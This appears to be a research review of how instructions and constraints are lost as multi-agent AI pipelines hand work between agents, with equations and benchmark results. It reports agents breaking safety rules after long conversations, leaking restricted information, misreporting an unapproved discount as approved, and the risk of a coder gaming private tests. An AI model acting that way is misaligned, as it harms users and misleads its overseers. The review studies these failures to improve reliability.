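A sub-agent typically starts with only some standing instructions and what the orchestrator writes. It has not seen the user's request, so the orchestrator has to work out what the sub-agent will need to know.

*PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models give each sub-agent the information it needs for its job and nothing else. Each of the 110 scenarios describes a team of two to six sub-agents and gives 7 to 13 pieces of information in shuffled order. The model assigns the pieces twice, once by listing their numbers and once by writing the actual prompts. One piece is always a distractor, such as advice on formatting prompts, which may help the orchestrator but is no use to any sub-agent. A model passes only if it makes no mistake for any role.

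On average, 33 commercial models passed 17.2% of the time. GPT-5.5 did best at 62.0%, followed by GPT-5.6 Terra at 42.7%. Claude Opus 4.8, a strong coding model, passed only 13.9% of the time.

These scores make most of the prompts look worse than they are, because a single error fails the whole scenario. When Opus 4.8 listed numbers, it included 95.3% of the required pieces, and 94.3% of the pieces it handed out were in the right place, but it passed only 17.7% of those tests. The typical failure is therefore a set of prompts with a few errors, which is still a problem if one of those errors is a missing constraint.

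Missing background is the hardest error to notice because the prompt still looks complete. Across the ten team layouts, models omitted the shared background for 12% to 39% of the roles that do the work and for 17% to 45% of the roles that review it. A reviewer in the furniture marketplace that wasn't told sellers need an invitation would have no reason to object to an open signup page.

Models also gave agents too much information. When listing numbers, they put an average of about 2.2 pieces per scenario into the wrong prompts, while GPT-5.5 put in about 0.5. Some of these pieces only add clutter, but others change what an agent can do. If a coder receives the private tests meant for the reviewer, it can write code that passes those tests without solving the user's problem.

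A third problem is that models confuse files. In one layout, a planning pair writes PLAN.md and a coding pair writes SOLUTION.md, and models sometimes gave one pair the instructions for the other's file. They sent two nearly identical instructions of this kind to a wrong role 23.7% and 26.6% of the time. In a similar layout with six roles, the rates were only 0.7% and 7.6%, so the confusion depends a good deal on how the team is set up. Some models also put the instruction to read a file inside that file, so the agent would see it only after opening the file.

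Identifying what each agent needs doesn't guarantee a good prompt. GPT-5.4 passed 25.5% of the tests when it listed numbers but only 2.3% when it wrote the prompts, although GPT-5.5 did better at writing. The scoring program looks for distinctive phrases from each piece, so it may count a good paraphrase as an omission. More reasoning didn't reliably help. On a subset of 30 scenarios, GPT-5.5 passed 63.3% at medium effort and 53.3% at both low and high effort.

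Sun and colleagues did not run the sub-agents, so their results can't show how many of these errors would have spoiled the finished work. They also wrote the answer key, and another team might draw some of the boundaries differently.

### When everything is forwarded

A developer could avoid many omissions by giving every agent the full record. The instruction then has to compete with everything else in the context. To produce each new token, a language model combines information from the earlier ones through a mechanism called attention. It has many attention heads working in parallel, and each head computes how much weight the current token, $t$, gives to every token $j$ up to that point:

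$$\alpha_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i=1}^{t}\exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $q_t$ is a list of $d$ numbers that the head computes from the current token, and $k_j$ is a similar list for token $j$. The better the two lists match, the larger the top of the fraction. The bottom adds up the same quantity for all the tokens, which makes the weights sum to 1. Every token added to the context therefore leaves less weight for the others. If all tokens matched equally well, an instruction of 50 tokens would get 5% of the weight in a context of 1,000 tokens and 0.05% in one of 100,000.

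In practice, tokens do not match equally well, and the exponential function strongly favours good matches. If one token of the instruction has a matching score of $s$ and all the others score zero, $s$ must be about 6.9 for that token to hold half the weight against 1,000 other tokens, and about 11.5 against 100,000. A model could therefore, in principle, learn to keep its focus on an instruction in a context a hundred times as long. It can also carry the instruction's content forward in later tokens. The formula shows how attention can spread thin, but it does not prove that a model will ignore an instruction in a long context.

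Some theoretical work assumes that missing step. *StateGate* (2026) assumes that the probability of an agent acting on a statement never rises as the context grows and eventually falls to zero. If each constraint also succeeds or fails independently, the chance of obeying all of them falls exponentially as the number of constraints grows. This conclusion depends on the dilution assumption, which the paper states openly.

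In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to connect attention with behaviour. They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different standing instructions, such as "Always reply in French", and tested after each round whether one of them still followed its own. LLaMA2-chat-70B drifted noticeably within eight rounds and began to follow the other copy's instruction. GPT-3.5 also drifted.

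In a smaller model, the researchers tracked how much weight one attention head gave to the instruction. The weight stayed nearly level while the chatbot wrote an answer and dropped sharply between turns. Dilution alone would have lowered it smoothly with every token, so something about the other speaker's text seems to matter as well. The researchers say this shows only that drift and falling attention occur together. Artificially raising the weight on the instruction improved compliance somewhat, which is modest evidence of a causal link. All these models are now old.

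### Drift in current models

*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of newer models on 103 tasks involving email, files, payments and similar tools. A user sets a task with a safety rule, talks with the agent about other things, and then asks it to resume. The researchers varied the length of the conversation and whether the user restated the rule at the end. The context was complete in every version. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent finished the task but broke the rule.

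| Model | Short, restated | Short, not restated | Long, restated | Long, not restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 9.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 8.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 31.1 |

For GPT-5.5, neither a long history nor an old rule increased violations by itself, but the combination raised them about twelvefold. The long histories contained only about 6,000 tokens, far fewer than these models can read, so an agent can stop following a rule long before the harness has to cut anything. The experiment measured behaviour, so it can't show whether attention was responsible. Some agents may have treated the resumed task as a new one to which the old rule no longer applied.

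Models don't always drift from an instruction as a conversation goes on. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) gave seven recent models a lasting instruction and checked their answers up to the twelfth turn. Average success was 90.9% on the third turn and 90.0% on the twelfth, and Gemini-3.1-Pro accounted for much of the failure. In 88.6% of the failures they found, the model could still state the rule correctly when asked, so asking an agent whether it remembers an instruction is a poor test of whether the agent will follow it.

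Bans may fade faster than requirements. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, had models read a policy file and then work through a long debugging session. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it included a required incident number every time. Its compliance with most of the other bans stayed high, and Gemma 4 31B followed nearly all the rules throughout. One possible reason is that each answer with an incident number serves as an example for the next, while an avoided bullet point leaves nothing to copy. These were formatting rules, and bans on harmful actions may behave differently.

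Forwarding everything also increases the number of instructions an agent has to follow at once. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules. With 80 rules, no model produced an essay that satisfied all of them. An orchestrator that copies every role's rules into every prompt could create the same problem.

Shortening the history doesn't necessarily help either. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine older, mostly small models on sequences of dependent steps, such as updates to several account balances. Each time the number of steps doubled, the odds of success fell by about 36% with the full history, and by about 50% with older turns dropped and the current state carried forward. The number of steps seemed to matter more than the amount of text, and the models apparently needed some of the earlier work that was dropped.

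## How the loss builds up over several hops

The supply-chain instruction passes through three handoffs before the executor places an order. A loss that looks tolerable at one handoff can become serious when each agent works from text the previous one has already shortened. The total loss depends on whether every hop loses the same share and whether later agents can recover what earlier ones dropped.

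### A constant loss at every hop

Suppose each hop loses the same share of the user's intent, $\varepsilon$. The first hop keeps $1-\varepsilon$, the second keeps the same share of what is left, and after $k$ hops the total loss is

$$L_k = 1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.03$, the loss is 14.1% after five hops and 26.3% after ten. These totals are slightly below 15% and 30% because each hop removes 3% of what remains.

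A share of intent is hard to measure, so it is easier to treat $\varepsilon$ as the chance that a hop drops a particular constraint. If a request has eight constraints and all of them must survive five hops, there are 40 chances to lose one. The probability that all eight survive is $0.97^{40}$, or about 30%, so most runs lose at least one constraint even though the average loss is only about one.

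The 30% figure assumes that constraints are lost independently, but a tight word limit probably makes an agent drop several at once. In the extreme case, each handoff has a 3% chance of dropping all eight constraints and otherwise keeps them all. The full set then survives five hops 86% of the time. The average number of constraints lost is the same as under independence, but the losses are concentrated in a few runs that lose all eight instead of being spread across most runs.

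The formula also assumes that every hop carries the same risk of loss and that nothing lost is recovered later. Neither assumption holds up well in experiments, but the second is easy to relax.

### When a later agent restores a constraint

Let $r$ be the chance that a hop restores a missing constraint, and let $s_k$ be the probability that the constraint is in force after $k$ hops. It is in force after the next hop if it was there and survived, or if it was missing and came back:

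$$s_{k+1} = (1-\varepsilon)\,s_k + r\,(1-s_k)$$

Survival settles at the level $s^*$ where each hop restores as much as it loses, so $\varepsilon s^* = r(1-s^*)$. Solving for $s^*$ gives

$$s^* = \frac{r}{\varepsilon+r}$$

For a constraint that starts out intact, the path to that level is

$$s_k = s^* + (1-s^*)(1-\varepsilon-r)^k$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.03$, a recovery rate $r$ of 0.01 gives long-run survival of 25%, a rate of 0.03 gives 50%, and a rate of 0.27 gives 90%. A low recovery rate makes little difference in a short chain. At $r = 0.01$, survival after ten hops is 74.9%, compared with 73.7% with no recovery. A person who reviews the work partway through the chain and notices an omission raises $r$ sharply at that hop.

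An agent that can reopen the user's request can read the cap of 500 sellers and restore it. An agent that can't see the request may restore a lost constraint only out of habit, as a coding agent might validate user input whether or not anyone asked it to. The work then complies with the request by coincidence.

Prompt attenuation concerns the difference in compliance between runs with a constraint in the prompt and runs without it. If agents restore the constraint purely out of habit, they do so equally often in both sets of runs. The difference after $k$ hops is then $(1-\varepsilon-r)^k$, which shrinks to zero faster than it would with no recovery. With $\varepsilon = 0.03$ and $r = 0.27$, compliance never falls below 90%, but the prompt's influence falls to 17% after five hops, so a developer who measures only compliance would miss this loss. The long-run level $r/(\varepsilon+r)$ describes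 the prompt's influence only if recovery comes from the prompt itself.

### What no later agent can know

A theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality, limits recovery when each agent sees only the previous agent's output. It uses mutual information, written $I(P;M)$, which measures in bits how much reading a message $M$ reduces uncertainty about the prompt $P$ on average. If the first agent writes $M_1$ from the prompt, the second writes $M_2$ from $M_1$ alone, and so on, then

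$$I(P;M_1) \ge I(P;M_2) \ge \dots \ge I(P;M_k)$$

Suppose the first agent in the furniture pipeline would write the same brief for an invite-only marketplace as for an open one. The later agents then get the same input in both cases, so they can't work out which one the user wanted, however well they reason. They have to guess, and they will probably guess an open marketplace because those are more common.

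*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) applies the theorem to teams of agents and gives a short proof in terms of error rates. An agent with the full context can imitate any rule for answering from the message by writing the message itself and then applying the rule. The best possible error rate with the full context therefore can't be higher than with the message alone.

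The theorem allows for a handoff that loses nothing, such as when an agent copies the prompt word for word. It also applies only if later agents get information about the prompt solely through the messages. If the harness forwards the prompt, each agent can read all of it, whatever the messages left out. Later agents can also recover part of the prompt's information from a file that an earlier agent wrote from it, which may be why coding agents can sometimes rediscover a forgotten feature on disk.

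Access to the source records can improve agents' decisions even when they already make the best possible use of the reports they receive. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) shows this in numerical experiments where specialists send short reports to a coordinator.

More information does not guarantee better work, though. Tran and Kiela treat an agent that uses a long context badly as if it saw only a degraded copy, and the theorem does not rank that copy against a well-written message, which may be more useful. In *Facts Without Rules*, GPT-5-mini leaked sensitive details less often when it worked from a good handoff than when it had the full information. An agent can also improve the work by running tests or searching the web, which add information about the code or the world but not about what the user asked for.

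Tran and Kiela compared single agents with several kinds of teams on questions that require combining several facts, giving both the same budget of thinking tokens. The single agent was best or statistically tied for best at every budget except the smallest. At 100 tokens, a sequential team averaged 36.4% correct and the single agent 29.0%. At 500 tokens, the team scored 37.6% and the single agent 39.0%. That gap is small, so passing messages reduced accuracy only slightly on this kind of question. The models tested were older ones, including Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-30B.

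### What forwarding the original problem recovers

The loss can be far larger on mathematics problems. *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) ran the same pipelines twice, first with each later stage seeing only the previous stage's output and then with the original problem added. The largest effect was for gemma-3-12B in a four-stage pipeline, which solved 15.0% of 200 problems when later stages didn't see the original problem and 55.5% when they did.

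On a second set of problems, the researchers tested whether the extra text helped only because it was longer. They added a version of the problem with nearly every word blanked out, and accuracy did not improve. Showing the later stages half of the problem also recovered almost none of the loss, although the researchers had registered a prediction that it would recover at least 30%. That result counts against the idea that intent is lost evenly, because a problem missing one essential condition may be as unsolvable as one missing three.

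A single call to gemma-3-12B solved 79.5% of the problems, so the pipeline still trailed by 24 points even when every stage could read the original problem. Across the tests in which a single call clearly beat the pipeline, forwarding the original problem recovered a median of 63% of the gap. The rest of the gap must have a cause other than missing information, perhaps splitting up the reasoning or distracting intermediate text.

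The wording of one stage's instructions largely determined the size of the loss. In a three-stage version, one stage was told to list the numerical quantities and the question, and the pipeline scored 36.5 points lower than when every stage could see the problem. When the researchers also told that stage to keep "every relationship stated between them", the difference fell to 7 points. Someone designing one stage at a time could easily leave out that clause, because a list of quantities looks like a complete answer to the instruction.

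The data processing inequality also suggests that forwarding the original should help more after a condensed handoff than before it, because anything an earlier stage learns from the original still has to pass through that handoff. In another pipeline, one handoff condensed the problem and the others restated it more fully. The accuracy of gemma-3-12B fell 2.5 points when only the stage before the condensed handoff received the original. It rose 23.5 points when only the stage after that handoff received it, nearly all of the 25 points gained by giving it to every stage. The later position did better for all seven models on both sets of problems.

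The models in these experiments had at most 24 billion parameters. The loss was smaller on the one non-mathematical task that Bu and colleagues could measure cleanly, so the 40-point effect is a poor guide to the loss to expect in an office workflow.

Mathematics problems are also unusually easy to repair, because a later stage can sometimes work out the missing content. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026) introduced one fault at the first stage of pipelines that did not forward the problem. The four models kept between 23% and 67% of their normal accuracy. According to the title, what a pipeline recovers depends on whether later stages can derive the correct content again. No agent can derive a cap of 500 sellers from the rest of a marketplace design. For constraints that only the user can supply, $r$ is probably close to zero unless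 an agent can see the request.

### When the first hop does most of the damage

A capable model can pass a message along many times with almost no loss if that is its only task. Zeng (*Faithful, Not Corrective*, 2026) wrote work briefs containing twelve facts, such as owners, deadlines and prohibitions, and sent them through six agents. Each agent saw only the previous message and had to reissue the complete brief in an assigned format. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, at least 97.3% of the facts survived six hops in every format. When the agents were told to convey every fact and keep names and numbers verbatim, all the facts survived.

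The small losses came mostly from converting the brief into its first format. A plain list of labelled values lost 2.7 points at the first hop and practically nothing afterwards. Ordinary prose instead declined slowly, losing 0.4 points in total over the six hops. Asking each agent to analyse the brief before passing it on made the messages longer but had no clear effect on accuracy.

A much weaker model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, kept losing facts. The table shows the results for two of the formats. The last column gives the average loss per hop after the first hop.

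| Format, weak model | Facts kept after hop 1 | Facts kept after hop 6 | Average loss per later hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose with an instruction to keep every fact | 96.2% | 81.7% | 3.2% |
| JSON with six fixed fields | 80.0% | 75.3% | 1.2% |

The 3.2% is close to the illustrative $\varepsilon$ of 0.03, but it comes from a model far smaller than those that run most agents. JSON showed the opposite pattern, losing 20% at the first hop and little after that, so one rate can't describe the whole chain. A developer who measured only the first handoff would greatly overestimate the later losses in JSON.

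Zeng also replaced one person's name with a wrong one after the third hop in the weak model's chains. Three hops later, the wrong name remained in 83% to 100% of those chains, depending on the format, and the correct name survived about equally well in unaltered chains. The change had no measurable effect on the other facts. Nothing else in the message implied the right name, so the later agents could not correct the error. A reliable channel preserves an early agent's misreading of a constraint just as well as a correct reading.

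Pure copying is a best case, because real agents turn a request into something else, such as a plan or a set of subtasks. Zeng cites an experiment by Ao and colleagues in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages, equivalent to losing about a quarter of the remaining accuracy at each stage. Zeng attributes such collapses to stages that transform the content. This explanation fits the difference between pure copying and the results in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, where multihop compression deactivated nearly every constraint.

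Some parts of a message are lost far more often than others. In *EAIR* (2026), a study of agent teams in business settings, 93.8% of first-hop summaries erased a manager's expression of doubt, while drift in the task's scope was at most 3.3% at every hop.

### Why average losses slow down

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) shows how unequal losses affect the average over a long series of edits. In the study, 19 models edited real documents from 52 fields. In each round trip, a model made a change, such as splitting an accounting ledger into separate files by category, and then undid it in a new session. A perfect model would return the original document, so the score measures how much of the content survived.

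If each round trip reduced the score by the same proportion, the score after the tenth would be the first score raised to the tenth power. The third column below shows this predicted score.

| Model | After 1 round trip | Constant-loss prediction for 10 | Actual score after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72.2% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 55.0% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 55.6% | 71.5% |
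| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 41.1% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | Below 0.1% | 14.7% |

Every model did better than the formula predicts, some by a wide margin. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 were nearly tied after one round trip but finished 16 points apart, so a single-step test can't reliably rank models for long chains.

The slowdown is unlikely to come from models recovering lost content. Each session started from the current version of the document, with no copy of the original, so a model could only guess at what had already disappeared.

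A better explanation is that some constraints are more easily lost than others. Suppose half the constraints in a prompt have a 6% chance of disappearing at each hop and the other half never disappear. The average loss at the first hop is 3%. After ten hops, 77% of the constraints survive, close to the 74% that would survive at a uniform 3% loss per hop. After 50 hops, 52% survive, compared with 22% at the uniform rate. The loss slows because most of the fragile constraints have already disappeared, even though no agent has restored any.

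The benchmark fits this pattern in at least one respect. Seventeen of the 19 models kept Python files essentially intact but did much worse in many fields outside programming. Longer documents also degraded more. For GPT-5.4, each additional 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 points after ten.

The smooth averages also hide sudden failures. Laban and colleagues counted a round trip as a critical failure if the score dropped by at least 10 points, and these failures accounted for about 80% of the total damage. With GPT-5.4, 13.9% of runs had a critical failure in the first round trip and 55.2% had one by the tenth. If the risk had stayed at 13.9% per round trip, 77.6% would have had one by then. A typical run therefore stays nearly intact for a while and then loses a large piece at once. For someone with a single important job, the chance of a critical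 failure is more useful to know than the average loss per step.

When the researchers extended the test to 50 round trips for four GPT models, the loss slowed, but none of the models' scores levelled off. GPT-5.4 scored 72.9% after ten round trips, 66.2% after 25 and 58.7% after 50.

Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest ones mostly kept it but introduced errors. Stronger models may therefore make attenuation harder to notice, since a reader is more likely to spot a missing section than a changed number. These tests measured damage to documents while the instruction for each edit stayed intact, so the rates can't be applied directly to prompts. The rates may also soon be out of date, since the final score rose from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4, which came out 16 months later.

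### Drift towards a model's defaults

Experiments with repeated translation show that the loss is steep at first and then levels off. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025), small models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, translated short English texts into other languages and back for up to 100 rounds. One news story was originally about a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell on a passing car. After 100 rounds through Thai, it was about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation after a rock caused an explosion.

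The researchers broke each text into small factual statements and had another model check them against the original. In the hardest version, each round translated the text through four other languages and back to English. After ten rounds, or 50 translations, only 5.4% of the content was still accurate. Most of the loss happened early, since the score was still 4% after 500 translations. A constant loss of about 6% per translation would also give 5.4% after 50, but it would leave almost nothing after 500. Accuracy fell much more slowly in a simpler chain that used only French, and for Llama the decline on news stories was over four times as steep with Thai as with French.

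Randomness in the model's output affected whether the loss continued. When Llama translated the stories into French and back with almost no randomness, accuracy slipped during the first two rounds and then stayed level. A model that always gives the same output for the same input will repeat itself once a round trip returns the text it started with. With more randomness, each round could introduce a new change, and the texts kept drifting. A stricter translation prompt also preserved more of the original. When the models rephrased the stories instead of translating them, factual accuracy declined more steadily and had not clearly levelled off by the hundredth round.

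A text that stops changing can settle close to the original or far from it. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) looked for the points where texts settle, which they call attractors. Six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama3-70B, each passed 20 human-written texts along chains of 50 steps. Every agent in a chain had the same task, which was to rephrase, take inspiration from or continue the text. The researchers tracked each text's toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

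To locate an attractor, they fitted a straight line that predicted a property's final value $x_{50}$ from its initial value $x_0$:

$$x_{50} = I + s\,x_0$$

If the slope $s$ lies between −1 and 1, repeating this process leads to the value $I/(1-s)$, whatever the starting text. The recovery equation has the same form, with $I = r$ and $s = 1-\varepsilon-r$, so it settles at $r/(\varepsilon+r)$. The only difference is that Perez and colleagues treated a whole chain of 50 agents as a single step.

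All the fitted lines had such an attractor, and its position varied by model. GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral-8x7B tended to lengthen them. Toxicity fell quickly to nearly zero. The pull toward the attractor was weakest when models rephrased a text, stronger when they took inspiration from it, and strongest when they continued it. Looser tasks leave more of the result to the model, and an agent that turns a request into a plan probably has more freedom than one that rephrases it.

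The fitted line has a single endpoint, so it can't describe some of the chains, in which the positivity of texts from both Llama models gathered around two values. The study also measured general features of style, not whether specific facts or orders survived. It still provides a mechanism for the "genericization" in the furniture marketplace. If each agent moves the design a little towards its usual idea of a marketplace, the final design can be the same whether or not the user asked for invitations.

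A rule that matches the model's default behaviour should therefore seem durable, because the model drifts toward that behaviour anyway. An unusual rule has to stay in the text passed between agents or be restored from the source. If it is lost, the model goes back to its default.

### When a chain weakens an unwanted influence

The same pull can be useful when the user would not want the influence. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* measured this on 32 cases in which only the first of three agents saw the untrusted comments. On a scale from −1 to 1, the shift caused by the comments fell from 0.171 to 0.105 and then to 0.078 along the chain.

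The first handoff removed 39% of the shift and the second removed 26% of what was left. A constant rate of 39% would have left 0.064 at the third agent. Testing whether the influence would eventually disappear would take a longer chain. The three values fit a curve that levels off at about 0.06, but any three values that decline at a slowing rate fit a curve of this kind.

The researchers also ran each model on the official evidence alone, without the comments or another agent's opinion, to get its own reading. In 366 of 576 handoffs, the stance an agent received differed from that reading. The agent changed the stance in 42% of these cases, and on average it moved 24% of the way back to its own reading. Larger disagreements led to larger corrections. A 24% correction at every handoff would leave 76% of the incoming influence each time, close to the 74% that survived the second handoff but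 above the 61% that survived the first.

The comments kept more of their influence when every agent could read them. The average shift for the second and third agents was 0.032 higher than when only the first agent saw the comments (about 0.12 instead of 0.09), but it was still below the first agent's 0.171. An agent that reads the comments along with another agent's judgment and the official evidence does not respond as strongly as the first agent did.

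The agents' explanations carried most of the influence. When an agent passed on its stance and reason together, the later agents ended up 0.097 away from their own readings on average. With the reason alone the distance was 0.067, and with only the numerical stance and confidence it was 0.021. Only 4.9% of the explanations repeated a claim from the comments, so searching the messages for the original claims would have missed nearly all of the effect. The experiment did not include a user's constraint, so it is an open question whether one would also survive better with a reason attached.

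The chains used GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents kept the stance they received 76% of the time when it came from a copy of the same model, compared with 53% when it came from a different model. The influence still faded in single-model chains, and neither the mix nor the order of the models made a detectable difference.

The instructions to the agents probably account for some of the fading. They told each agent that the previous judgment was "for reference only" and that it should form its own from the evidence. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, the executor was instead told to treat the handoff as authoritative, and it often followed handoffs that had turned a binding condition into a caveat. Telling agents to doubt what they receive may therefore weaken both a manipulation and the user's request, if both arrive only through the previous agent's message. An agent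 that gets the request directly from the user can doubt other agents' messages without doubting the request.

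## What lost intent does to the reliability of the finished work

The finished work can still be correct after a constraint is lost, because a later agent may check the source, a reviewer may stop the action, or the model may do what the user wanted by default. The work can also fail even though every agent completes its own part, because together they break a limit that none of them was tracking. Researchers have to follow individual failures to the end of a workflow to learn how often a damaged instruction leads to a wrong result.

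### Failures in five company workflows

*EAIR* did this with five simulated company workflows, each with a rule that has to hold across several agents. It used ten models from seven vendors, including GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, and its main experiments had 1,020 runs. For every run, it recorded separately whether the agents broke the rule, whether the breach reached the final decision or an outsider, whether a later step stopped it, and whether the agents finished the task.

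| Workflow | Rule that should hold | Runs that broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Several service agents compensate one customer | The total stays under a shared cap | 47 of 60 |
| A reviewer investigates an incident that a powerful vice president blames on a vendor | The finding follows the evidence | 24 of 120 |
| Sales agents pass along the status of a discount | The customer's email gives the true status | 38 of 150 |
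| A relay agent puts a question to a specialist with wider access | The requester sees only permitted information | 70 of 90 |
| A router assigns a contract review | The reviewer has the policy the review depends on | 149 of 240 |

Only some of these failures are prompt attenuation. In the compensation workflow, each payment stayed within the agent's own limit but the total exceeded the cap, which can happen even when every message arrives intact. The vendor case mostly reflects deference to rank, since reviewers wrongly blamed the vendor in only 1.7% of runs when an intern made the same claim. The discount and relay workflows come closest, because a status or a permission has to travel with the message. In the contract workflow, other reviewers' confidence outweighed the need for a particular policy.

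The share of failures that reached the final output varied widely. The specialist in the relay workflow could ask what the requester was allowed to see, but never did in 90 runs. It made 73 improper disclosures, and the relay forwarded 70 of them. No requester received an employee's pay, but 21 of 30 answers about staff revealed performance ratings. Models may treat pay as private without being told to. That would fit Chen's finding that forgetting a written rule does the most damage when the rule is an ordinary company policy.

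The discount workflow caught more errors. In one run, a finance manager said they were personally inclined to support an 18% discount, which the pricing committee had not approved. A summary left out that caveat, the customer database recorded the request as reviewed, and the email to the customer presented the discount as approved. Errors of this kind appeared at a handoff in 96 cases, and later steps corrected 60 of them before the customer saw anything.

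In 149 of 240 runs of the contract workflow, the router bypassed the reviewer who held the needed policy, and the reviews were less likely to find the contract's decisive problem. But only 6 runs went through the whole sequence of failures and ended in approval.

About 96% of the relay's failures got through, compared with 38% of the discount errors and 4% of the routing failures. These percentages count different things, so only their rough order means much. That order may be explained by the next step in each workflow. The relay's answers were delivered whether they were good or bad, while a contract still needed someone to sign it.

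A better model helped in some workflows and not in others. GPT-5.6 Terra misrouted only 16.7% of contracts but leaked restricted information in 66.7% of relay runs. Mistral Large 3 misrouted 91.7% of contracts and leaked restricted information in 100% of relay runs. Four of the five failures occurred with all ten models.

The researchers also repaired the workflows and reran each one 20 times with a single model. When the delegated question included the requester's permissions, the agents disclosed nothing improper and still answered every time. This suggests that the specialists had leaked information because they lacked the permission record. Across all five repaired workflows, the original failure recurred in 3 of 100 runs. But new audits of the same runs found 30 other problems, so a workflow that passes a test for one rule can still break another.

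### How many failures start with a lost instruction

The *EAIR* workflows were designed to provoke particular failures, so their failure rates don't show how often ordinary agent systems fail. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected records of seven agent frameworks at work (1,642 records in the latest version) and sorted the failures into 14 types. The table regroups these types by whether an agent lost, misread or departed from what it was told.

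| Type of failure | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| Disobeying the task specification | 12% |
| Drifting away from the task | 7% |
| Not asking for clarification | 7% |
| Losing the conversation history | 3% |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 2% |
| Withholding information | 1% |
| **All lost or misread instructions** | **32%** |
| Missing or incorrect verification | 17% |
| Repeating steps | 16% |
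| Acting against its own reasoning | 13% |
| Not recognizing when to stop | 12% |
| Other | 10% |

Attenuation probably accounts for between about 6% and 32% of the failures. The upper figure is generous because it includes cases where an agent may have disobeyed a specification that was complete in its context, and the records don't always show why. The lower figure counts only lost history, withheld information and ignored input, the categories in which information failed to get from one place to another. These percentages are shares of the failures, so they don't measure how many runs fail. The failures also came from older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

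Different numbers from the same research still circulate. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of agent failures, attributes about 42% of failures to specification issues and 37% to misalignment between agents. Those figures match an earlier version of the paper, and the latest has about 44% and 32%. In both versions, specification issues include repeating steps and not knowing when to stop, so not all of these failures came from a bad or lost instruction.

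*EAIR* ran its auditing agent on 100 of these older records and found one clear case in which a lost constraint made the answer wrong. A user had asked for a count of edits up to June 2023. The orchestrator passed on the request, a web-browsing agent returned a current total with data running into 2025, and the orchestrator gave that as the final answer without qualification.

Newer evidence puts more weight on what agents do after a mistake. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, classified 3,211 failed runs in which agents exchanged answers over several rounds, on tasks from medicine to finance. Failures to recover from an error and to reach a sound joint decision were more common than isolated mistakes in the first round. Many problems appeared only after the agents had seen one another's answers, and teams sometimes kept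 a wrong framing of the question from round to round. These agents were discussing the tasks as peers, and agents in a chain have fewer chances to object. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), researchers planted an error in the first agent's instructions, and in chain workflows each agent adopted it from the one before.

Final checks often miss errors caused by lost intent because they test something easier than whether the work fulfills the request. Cemri and colleagues describe verifiers that perform only superficial checks, such as whether code compiles. When they added a check against the user's overall objective to one system, task success improved by 15.6%.

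### What the 17.2-fold figure measures

The often-repeated statistic that agent teams amplify errors 17.2 times comes from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). It does not measure the loss of meaning in handoffs, although *Your Agents Are Playing Telephone* cites it as evidence of that loss.

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave every arrangement the same tools, prompts and computing budget. The 17.2 figure comes from "independent" teams, in which agents work in parallel without exchanging messages and the software joins their outputs. Since these agents don't hand work to each other, the figure can't measure how a chain of handoffs affects an instruction.

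The "trace-level" factor estimates, from the execution logs, how much extra work coordination failures cause, with the single agent set at 1. It does not compare rates of wrong answers. The table also includes two more familiar measures. A context omission is a failure to use something already established that the current step needs.

| Arrangement | Trace-level factor | Average success | Context omissions |
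|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 15.8–25.2% |
| Independent, no messages | 17.2 | 37.0% | 24.1% |
| Decentralized, all agents talk to one another | 7.8 | 47.7% | 11.2% |
| Centralized, through an orchestrator | 4.4 | 46.3% | 8.3% |
| Hybrid, an orchestrator and some peer messages | 5.1 | 45.2% | Not given |

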